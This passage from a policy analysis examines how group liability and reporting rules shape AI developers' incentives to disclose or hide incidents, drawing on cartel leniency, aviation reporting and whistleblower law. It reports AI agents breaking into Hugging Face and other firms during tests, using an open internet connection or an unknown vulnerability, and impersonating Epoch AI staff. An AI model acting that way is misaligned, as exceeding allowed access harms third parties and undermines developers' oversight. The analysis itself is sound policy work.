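Hugging Face detected the agents in its systems, but the two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed Anthropic's models. A victim that notices a break-in must also work out whose model was responsible. If 60 per cent of victims notice a break-in and half of those can trace it to the developer, the chance of outside detection is 30 per cent.

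Under the equal fine, reporting such a break-in would cost the developer that discovers it $110 million, while staying silent would cost it an expected $30 million. The fine would also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs to find its first three, which under the equal fine would have cost every member $300 million. Anthropic started that search because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had kept quiet to protect the group, Anthropic might never have searched, and its victims might still not know.

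Shared residual liability would change little if D could afford to compensate the victim. The other firms would owe nothing, so they would have no financial reason to protect D. D would still be tempted to hide the break-in, as it is under ordinary liability.

Joint and several liability is more promising because each defendant can reduce what it owes by proving that another was at fault. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Irregular case. Once the incidents were public, the developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular replied that this was not a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action. A source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards. The public learned a good deal about the mistake from these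 statements, even though the companies were defending their reputations rather than disputing damages.

All of that came out after Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. Once somebody has made a claim, contribution gives a company a reason to show whose fault the incident was, but it gives no reason to reveal an incident the victim has missed. If X and Y would split a $100 million loss equally, each saves $50 million when the victim never finds out.

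A claim may not make the evidence public either. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable injury claims in America settle before judgment. X could show Y its evidence, then agree to keep the documents private in return for a larger payment. The owner of Three Mile Island and the reactor's manufacturer settled in 1983, when their trial was producing evidence embarrassing to both.

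### A catastrophe whose cause can stay hidden

Suppose malicious software shuts down payment systems and does $60 billion of damage. Everyone can see the damage, but only a few engineers know that an agent built by D wrote the software. In a much smaller example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a woman whose bank login has been stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

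Under the equal fine, a member that knows the cause would lose $110 million by reporting it and an expected $60 million by keeping quiet, so it would probably keep quiet. Shared residual liability puts far more money at stake. In the four-firm example, A would owe $19.8 billion if a court found D liable. If A's engineers recognise D's agent in the evidence, reporting it would cost A about that much. Keeping quiet would cost an expected $11.9 billion, because investigators may find the cause anyway.

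So A has a $7.9 billion incentive to hide the cause of its rival's disaster. Without the scheme, A could help investigators without having to pay for the damage. Firms B and C would also prefer D to win in court, and all three might share lawyers and experts with it. This is a serious weakness in a proposal meant to make rivals monitor each other, because firms with good reason to watch D before a disaster would also have good reason to defend it afterwards.

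A would have more reason to expose D if investigators suspected A. Suppose A could afford the whole $60 billion and would have to pay it if a court wrongly held A responsible. Exposing D would then be cheaper for A than staying silent if the chance of that mistake were above about 13 per cent. Rivals are therefore most likely to talk when investigators know that AI caused the disaster but not whose AI it was.

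Under joint and several liability, X and Y both gain from silence until someone connects the damage with AI. After the victims sue, X will want to prove Y's fault, but only if Y can pay. Suppose the damage is $2 billion and Y has $500 million. X can recover $500 million whether the court puts Y's share at 60 or 80 per cent, so X gains nothing from further evidence of Y's carelessness. X would have little reason to investigate a small, reckless partner that had already run out of money.

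| Case | Equal fine | Shared residual liability | Joint and several liability with contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss inside one developer | Hides it: $110 million to report, $5 million to stay silent | Small legal risk from reporting; rivals want to know privately | Small legal risk from reporting |
| Fault a partner notices | A member hides it: $110 million against $20 million | No effect on the partner | Partner warns the developer, but probably not the authority |
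| Break-in at another company | Hides it: $110 million against $30 million | Only the responsible firm gains from silence, if it can pay | Companies keep quiet until a claim, then blame each other |
| Catastrophe with a hidden cause | Hides the cause: $110 million against $60 million | Other firms gain billions from hiding the cause, unless they are suspects | Companies blame partners that can pay |

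Under the equal fine, firms gain by staying silent in every row, whatever the percentages, but that gain is not always the largest. In a catastrophe, shared residual liability could make revealing the truth far more expensive for the firms that know it.

### How AI developers differ from villagers

AI engineers can change employers more easily than a Russian peasant could leave his village, since he first had to clear his family's arrears. Their employers also compete fiercely, whereas a peasant's neighbours did not usually want to put him out of business. Some of these differences make it harder to keep an AI incident quiet.

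The group is also small. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' safety association, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six companies can coordinate easily and can probably guess who broke a promise to stay silent. But a small group leaves out other companies that know about incidents. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, so it could expose a member's incident without paying anything if the equal fine applied only to members.

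Competition has not yet led developers to report each other's incidents. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies' own disclosures, companies that AI agents had broken into, and government evaluators. The brief does not list tip-offs from rival developers, perhaps because rivals did not know about the incidents. Since rivals seem to make few reports, an equal fine might not suppress many.

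Rivalry can still encourage a company to disclose its own failures. In its July report, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own incidents differed. For example, Anthropic's models had used an open internet connection, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown software vulnerability. Such a comparison can help the company that looks better. But if all members were fined equally, a careful company's report would cost each of them, itself included, $100 million.

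Engineers who change jobs take their old employer's secrets with them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired an engineer from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. An engineer who moves from D to A may know about D's near misses. Under ordinary liability, A would lose little if she told a journalist about them. Under the equal fine, A would have to pay too, so it would want her to stay silent as much as D would. Job moves would then spread knowledge of near misses within the industry but not to the public.

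Staff sometimes speak out together, as when high-ranking employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July 2026 about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). But signing a general warning is much safer than describing a near miss at one's own company.

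Outside evaluators have no close equivalent in the village, and how much they disclose seems to depend on the terms they work under. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with no customers to protect. According to AISI's *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its own research systems on 28 July, and the institute published its findings a week later. Irregular, which works for the developers, waited for them to speak first.

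An evaluator with extensive access can discover a great deal, but the developer still decides what it may examine. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation therefore could not cover OpenAI's weak response to the first signs of trouble in late May, and OpenAI's own investigation process was also off limits.

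Victims of an AI incident have the most freedom to report it. In October, during another company's test, AI agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch AI described the events in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. It didn't need any developer's permission, and a fine on developers would have cost it nothing.

### What developers tell each other

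Confidentiality contracts let developers learn about each other's failures without the public finding out. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models (such as ways to get around safeguards), threats to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities (such as helping with cyberattacks or acting autonomously). At first, only members could take part, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

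Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of "jailbreaks", which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. In February 2026, the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that this had helped companies improve their safeguards. The forum plans a trial with other frontier developers. It also wants to share some tools that it considers too sensitive to publish, which is reasonable because a working jailbreak could help criminals as well as engineers.

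The public sees very little of this exchange. The Frontier Model Forum's page on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three public updates in fourteen months, and none describes a particular incident. Felstead also found very few public details about how the sharing works.

Members may use what they learn through the forum only for approved purposes. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine such purposes, including model evaluations, safety research and better safeguards. Reporting another member to an authority is not among them. Suppose D tells A in confidence about a near miss. A can test its own models for the fault, but if it reports D to an authority, it risks breaking the agreement and losing access to later warnings.

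The same document argues that voluntary sharing usually suits near misses better than formal reports do, because officials might miss serious cases if every false alarm required a report. It also warns that organisations will "rationally limit what they share" if sharing information creates a duty to report it. This warning from the industry is close to the reporting inequality. The members have an interest in making it, but it is plausible.

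An equal fine would probably push more near misses into this private channel. Suppose D knows about a fault that gives each of the other five members a 10 per cent chance of an incident, and that each incident would have a 30 per cent chance of coming out. D then faces an expected $15 million in fines for its rivals' incidents. It can avoid them by warning its rivals privately, while an official report would cost it $110 million. The warning would make all five rivals safer, which is a benefit of group liability. But customers, smaller developers and victims would learn nothing from it, and a regulator counting reports would see an improvement without knowing why.

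The members would also have a reason to avoid putting the warning in writing. A document that explained D's near miss to five competitors could reach the authority through a court case or a leak and cost every member $100 million. So they might share less detail than they do now, even with each other.

Competitors can know as little about an incident as the public does, and in 2026 the private channel did not obviously work better than publication. Anthropic says it began its review two days after OpenAI's public announcement, and in response to it. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misbehaving about two months earlier. If OpenAI warned the forum before the announcement, the warning did not lead Anthropic to search the way the announcement did. The agreement may not have covered the problem, since its categories are weaknesses, threats and capabilities, not incidents as such.

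### Antitrust law and safety cooperation

Developers that want to monitor each other must also consider antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that harm customers, such as some agreements on prices or output. American regulators have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to write new ones. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that uncertainty leads companies to abandon useful joint projects. He wants regulators to say that joint safety testing and common categories for incident reports are usually legal.

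The argument intensified on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work did not need to wait for an exemption. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

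Officials were unsympathetic to the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down for safety as ordinary cooperation or give it special protection.

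Most of this antitrust dispute concerns a joint slowdown, not incident reports. A developer that tells a regulator or the public about its own incident has made no agreement with a competitor, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for not reporting. The law also hasn't stopped developers from cooperating privately. By mid-September OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), and the forum's members had been sharing information since the previous year. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

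An antitrust exemption could even leave the public less informed. It would lower the legal risk of telling a competitor about a near miss but not the risk of telling the public. Combined with an equal fine, it would give developers a reason to keep incidents among themselves and legal protection for doing so. Friedman would add an antitrust exemption to shared residual liability. Under that arrangement, the exemption would help firms prevent disasters but could also help them agree on a common defence after one.

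Antitrust law may matter more when developers punish a careless member, for example by expelling it from an industry body. Abbott would deny protection to collaborations that exclude companies without a technical or investment-based reason. A developer expelled from a joint testing programme could claim that its rivals were using safety as a pretext for excluding it. The rivals would need to show what it had done wrong, and under an equal fine, producing that evidence in court could cost each of them $100 million.

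## Rules that could make reporting pay within a liable group

Under the reporting inequality, a member of a liable group discloses a hidden incident only if (1 − d)s + r is less than q(s + k). At the baseline, the penalty s is 100, retaliation r is 10 and the chance q of outside detection is 0.3, so a member expects to lose 110 by reporting and 30 by staying silent. An authority can narrow the gap by excusing reporters from part of the penalty (d), punishing members that hide incidents (k), finding more incidents itself (q) or protecting people who report from retaliation (r). Governments have tried all of these in other industries, though seldom where innocent members of a group are also punished.

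### Leniency for the first to report

Leniency raises d, which at the baseline must exceed 0.8 for reporting to leave a member better off. A member excused from exactly 80 per cent of the penalty would lose 20 to the remaining penalty and 10 to retaliation, the same 30 it expects to lose by keeping quiet.

A smaller discount can work if members don't trust each other. Suppose only the first reporter is excused from half the penalty. Reporting then costs 60. While a member expects the others to stay silent, silence costs 30 and is still the better choice. But if the others' likely reports raise the chance of discovery to 0.9, silence costs 90 and reporting pays. The balance tips when that chance passes 0.6. In a group of five whose members decide independently, each of the other four would need only a 13 per cent chance of reporting to tip it. In a group of two, the other member would need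 a 43 per cent chance. (These figures assume that a member that reports gets there first.)

Competition authorities use this kind of race against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. The US Department of Justice introduced leniency in 1978 but received only about one application a year. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and applications rose to more than one a month.

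In a 2009 paper in the American Economic Review, the economist Nathan Miller studied twenty years of American cartel prosecutions. Cartel discoveries rose around the time the new programme began in 1993, then fell below their earlier level. Miller estimated that the programme had raised the detection rate by roughly 60 per cent and cut the rate at which cartels formed by about as much.

Those estimates depend on a model, because nobody can count the cartels that were never caught. Suppose 100 cartels form and the authority catches 10 per cent of them, or ten. If leniency then has the effects Miller estimated, 40 cartels form and the authority catches 16 per cent, or about six. The programme has worked well, even though the authority catches fewer cartels. But the count could also fall from ten to six if the programme led cartels to hide better.

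Evidence from Europe is less encouraging. Steffen Brenner found in 2009 that investigations became about a year and a half shorter after the European Commission introduced leniency in 1996, but he found no clear sign that cartels had become less stable. In a laboratory experiment that Maria Bigoni and three other economists published in 2012, leniency reduced the number of cartels, but the surviving ones charged higher prices. Participants systematically reported cartels only when they received a reward as well as immunity for doing so.

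Leniency suits cartels better than most AI incidents. Every member knows about the cartel, and it usually lasts for years, so each has time to worry that another will report first. If only developer D's engineers know about a near miss, no other developer can report it before D does. The Irregular case was more like a cartel in this respect, since several companies knew about related break-ins. A discount for the first reporter might have led Google to report its cases sooner. But if the authority had treated all the break-ins as one issue, Google would have had no discount left to claim once Anthropic had published.

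Leniency also causes problems when the group includes innocent members. If D could claim full immunity for its own incident, it would lose only the 10 in retaliation, while every other member paid 100. D's expected loss from an incident would fall from 30 to 10, so it would have less reason to prevent one. The others' expected loss would rise from 30 to 100. They would watch D much more closely, but would probably put at least as much effort into getting the rule repealed.

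The authority could deny leniency to the culprit, but the culprit is often the only member that knows about the failure. The authority might do better to excuse the whole group whenever any member reports, and leave D to pay for the actual harm. Innocent members would then have no financial reason to punish the reporter. The *Russkaya Pravda* did something similar when it excused communities that gave up a killer.

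### Rules that do not need a culprit

Dillbary warned that shared liability can reward silence, but he thinks some of its faults can be fixed. *The Case Against Collective Liability* proposes a remedy for certain situations that would avoid the need to identify the culprit. It is meant for fields such as medical malpractice, civil rights violations, assault and larceny.

Liability that didn't depend on finding a culprit would remove one reason for silence. The surgeon in the operating room example could afford to pay four colleagues to keep quiet because their evidence would have cost the surgeon $400. If the hospital paid for any harm its staff caused, whoever was at fault, their silence would be worth much less to the surgeon. The exclusive liability that Trout favours would have much the same effect in a chain of AI companies.

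However, such a rule would not expose hidden incidents. Whichever company has to pay still saves money by hiding an incident that no outsider has noticed, so the rule would need to be combined with one that rewards reporting.

### Penalties for hiding

A separate penalty for concealment raises k. Without leniency, and at the baseline chance of discovery, k must exceed about 267, on top of the original penalty of 100. The penalty needed falls quickly as leniency increases and outside detection improves.

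| What k must exceed | 5% chance of discovery | 30% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | 2,100 | 267 | 83 |
| Reporter excused from half the penalty | 1,100 | 100 | 0 |
| Reporter excused from 80% of the penalty | 500 | 0 | No penalty needed |

The left-hand column is the discouraging one because it uses 5 per cent, the assumed chance that outsiders would find a near miss inside one developer. If every member owed $100 million for such a near miss, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $2.1 billion. California's current maximum for a violation of its reporting law is $1 million.

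Losing permission to operate can cost a company more than a fine. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators, later admitted that the report was false, and paid a criminal fine of $500,000, a trivial sum for General Motors. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. California could do this because driverless cars need a permit, which frontier AI models do not.

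Penalties for hiding can also discourage people who hesitate from reporting later. Suppose k is 300. A prompt report costs 110 and silence costs 120, so a member reports. But if a manager delays past the deadline, and the penalty also applies to late reports, confessing costs 410 and silence still costs 120, so the manager will never come forward. To change that, the authority would have to waive more than 290 of the 300 for members that report late voluntarily, and then members would lose little by waiting to see whether anyone noticed.

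Within a liable group, making concealment an offence also gives innocent members a reason to stay quiet. A developer that had no part in a rival's incident but kept it secret now has an offence of its own to hide. It then shares the rival's guilt as well as its liability, as in the modern sense of krugovaya poruka. A short grace period and a clear rule about who must report would reduce this danger.

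### Auditors who work for the company

Outside audits raise q. They cannot make reporting pay by themselves, but if they raise q from 0.3 to 0.6, reporters need 50 per cent leniency instead of 80 per cent.

In a White House accord in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire outside auditors, but the accord set no dates. On 3 December they agreed to hire the auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year. By then they must also announce how they will introduce controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The summer's break-ins fit that description. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance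 by the same date.

The promises are voluntary and, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The accord also doesn't define who may do the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it leaves out what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so one company could hire a demanding auditor and another could hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does lack these rules.

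It also matters whom the auditors tell. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said company boards would independently review the auditors' reports. An auditor who finds an undisclosed break-in and tells only the board does not change q, because the board can also keep it secret. For q to rise, the auditor must be allowed or required to tell an authority.

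An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the terms of an audit can affect what auditors report. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution for the regulator. In a study published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists changed this for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. Auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the economists made several changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

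More than a hundred researchers and practitioners have asked AI companies for some of the same protections in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks for evaluators that no frontier developer owns, that do no other significant business with the developers, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. It also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and examine significant incidents of real-world harm.

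Group liability would make it harder for auditors to be independent. If an auditor worked for four of six developers and reported an incident at one of them, the report would cost all four clients money. Even a client with no incidents of its own would have a reason to prefer a less inquisitive auditor the next year. Paying auditors from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would weaken that pressure, especially if the authority also chose them.

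### Insurers, lawyers and reports that nobody writes

Insurers should want to know what went wrong at a company they insure, but their wish to avoid paying for lawsuits can keep them from finding out, as has happened after cyberattacks on American companies. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others.

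Early data breaches often exposed customers' personal information and led to expensive lawsuits, so insurers brought lawyers in at the start. American law generally keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, and this protection can cover an investigator the lawyer hires. Insurers kept up the practice for other attacks, such as ransomware, although these led to fewer lawsuits. In 2020, outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of the investigations carried out by CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company.

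Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences, and kept the findings from most of the client's staff. The lawyers routinely refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. Law firms were increasingly telling investigators not to write a final report. One investigator recalled dealing with a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and knew nothing about the relevant security standards.

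This lowers q in the inequality. It also makes k harder to apply, because an authority has to prove what a company knew. Insurers are also worse off, because they can't learn which defences work.

The interviews show that these practices exist, but are weak evidence of how common they are. Woods told The Stack that the extreme American approach is much less prevalent in the UK, where litigation over breaches matters less, which supports the idea that lawsuits drive these practices. American law firms also give this sort of advice openly. Baker Donelson recommends keeping analysis out of any investigation report that might not be confidential, and discussing the effects of a breach orally until the findings are firm. Some courts have become more sceptical about whether such reports are confidential, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, which suggests that companies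 consider who receives updates and how. If lawyers respond by putting even less on paper, the courts' scepticism could leave victims with less evidence.

The mutual insurer that Friedman and Trout hope for could face the same temptation on a larger scale, because it would pay for every member's disasters. But an insurer can also use its payouts to bring findings out. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A developer waiting for $100 million would find it hard to refuse to provide one. The condition would not reveal near misses, which produce no claim, or incidents that a developer would rather pay for itself than disclose.

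### Protecting the engineers who know

Whistleblower protection lowers r. This barely helps a company at the baseline, because even without retaliation, reporting costs 100 and silence costs 30. It can help an employee much more. Suppose an engineer would lose $50,000 on shares if her employer had to pay a group fine, and $1 million in pay if it fired her for reporting. Almost all of her loss would come from retaliation, so a law that reliably protected her job would remove most of her reason to keep quiet.

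Employees have good reason to fear retaliation for reporting. In a 2010 paper in the Journal of Finance, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee was fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed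 to a dismissal, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

These provisions follow the advice of Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), who recommended whistleblower protection and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. But they leave gaps where a liable group would most need information. An engineer who sees a minor near miss may have no violation or catastrophic danger to report. A salesperson who overhears an account of it is not covered, nor are contractors like the General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom. The law is also written for employees who report their own employer, so an engineer at developer A who learns about an incident at developer D would need some other protection. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, but a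 near miss often breaks no law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further. As introduced, it would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports about a developer's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive those rights.

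Rewards may encourage more reporting than protection does. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where American law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money that the government recovers, but only 14 per cent elsewhere. Other differences between healthcare and other industries could explain some of the gap, though it is large. A group fine would make such rewards very large. If six developers each paid $100 million and the engineer received 10 per cent of the total, she would collect $60 million. For that much money, someone might exaggerate a harmless fault or let a small one grow, so an authority would need to cap the reward and check the evidence carefully.

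### How aviation protects people who report

A safe harbour is a promise that a timely report will not be used, or not fully used, against the person who made it. It raises d, and if it also hides the reporter's name, it lowers r. A safe harbour for near misses needs to do both, because with a 5 per cent chance of outside discovery, a member with complete immunity would still lose 10 through retaliation if it reported, and only 5 if it stayed silent.

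The best-known example began in 1974, when a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Six weeks after the near miss, in December, a TWA airliner on the same approach flew into the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, whose analysts remove the names before adding the reports to a public database.

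The FAA's rules forbid it from using these reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with the names still attached. If the FAA learns about a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a person who sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no other in the previous five years. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace benefits from reporting it even if nobody noticed, because the report can prevent a fine or suspension if the FAA finds out later.

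Regulation 376/2014, the European Union's version, relies more on employers. Aviation staff must report certain safety events within 72 hours, usually to their own company, which then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Governments must not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only from a report, though national criminal law still applies. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

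NASA has received around two million reports, so people will evidently report their mistakes when doing so does them little harm. The total doesn't show how many near misses went unreported or how many accidents the reports prevented. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't be used to measure how often something happens.

Several proposals would copy the system for AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a two-track database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. Insurers lack the data to price AI risks, and CSIS considers the database the cheapest of its four remedies. Trout and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of severe incidents alongside a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST.

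NIST would be a sensible choice for the same reason as NASA, since it does not punish developers. But the FAA could promise pilots leniency because it was the agency that would otherwise have suspended them, whereas NIST cannot stop a state attorney general from suing a developer. Anonymity would also be harder to protect, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. If one of them reported that hundreds of agents had attacked a model-sharing platform, people would soon work out which developer it was.

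The database might itself be dangerous, because a collection of unfixed faults would be very useful to a hacker. Some of the 23 experts who contributed to the paper by Pustozerova and colleagues worried about leaks and attacks on the reporting systems.

### Protecting the report but not the harm

The main objection to safe harbours and leniency is that a developer has less reason to spend money on prevention if it can eliminate its penalty with a timely report. Victims may also lose the best evidence, especially if the developer can put every embarrassing document into its report and declare the report confidential.

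The authority can answer much of this objection with a narrower promise, agreeing not to fine a developer over its report while letting victims keep their right to compensation and to the underlying evidence, such as activity logs. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar bargain for cyberattacks. The materials companies produce while responding to an attack would be confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, but companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Engineers could then write frankly about what to fix without preventing victims from finding out what had failed.

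Antitrust law already makes a distinction of this kind. Under an American law of 2004, a cartel member that receives leniency for reporting and helps the victims with their lawsuits has to pay only for the harm from its own sales, without the usual tripling of damages. Members that kept quiet remain jointly and severally liable for the harm from all the cartel's sales.

Letting victims still claim damages makes reporting less attractive. Suppose an incident has done 40 of harm to a company that has not noticed it. If the developer reports, it escapes the fine of 100 but pays the victim 40 and loses 10 to retaliation, or 50 in all. If it stays silent, it has a 0.3 chance of paying both the fine and the damages, an expected 42. It therefore stays silent, but a penalty of 27 for hiding the incident would be enough to make it report. Without the safe harbour, the penalty would have to exceed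 360.

Victims also need developers to keep the evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker can compromise an AI agent gradually, so the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices. A safe harbour could require a developer to preserve its logs from the day it reports an incident. A developer that deleted them would lose the protection.
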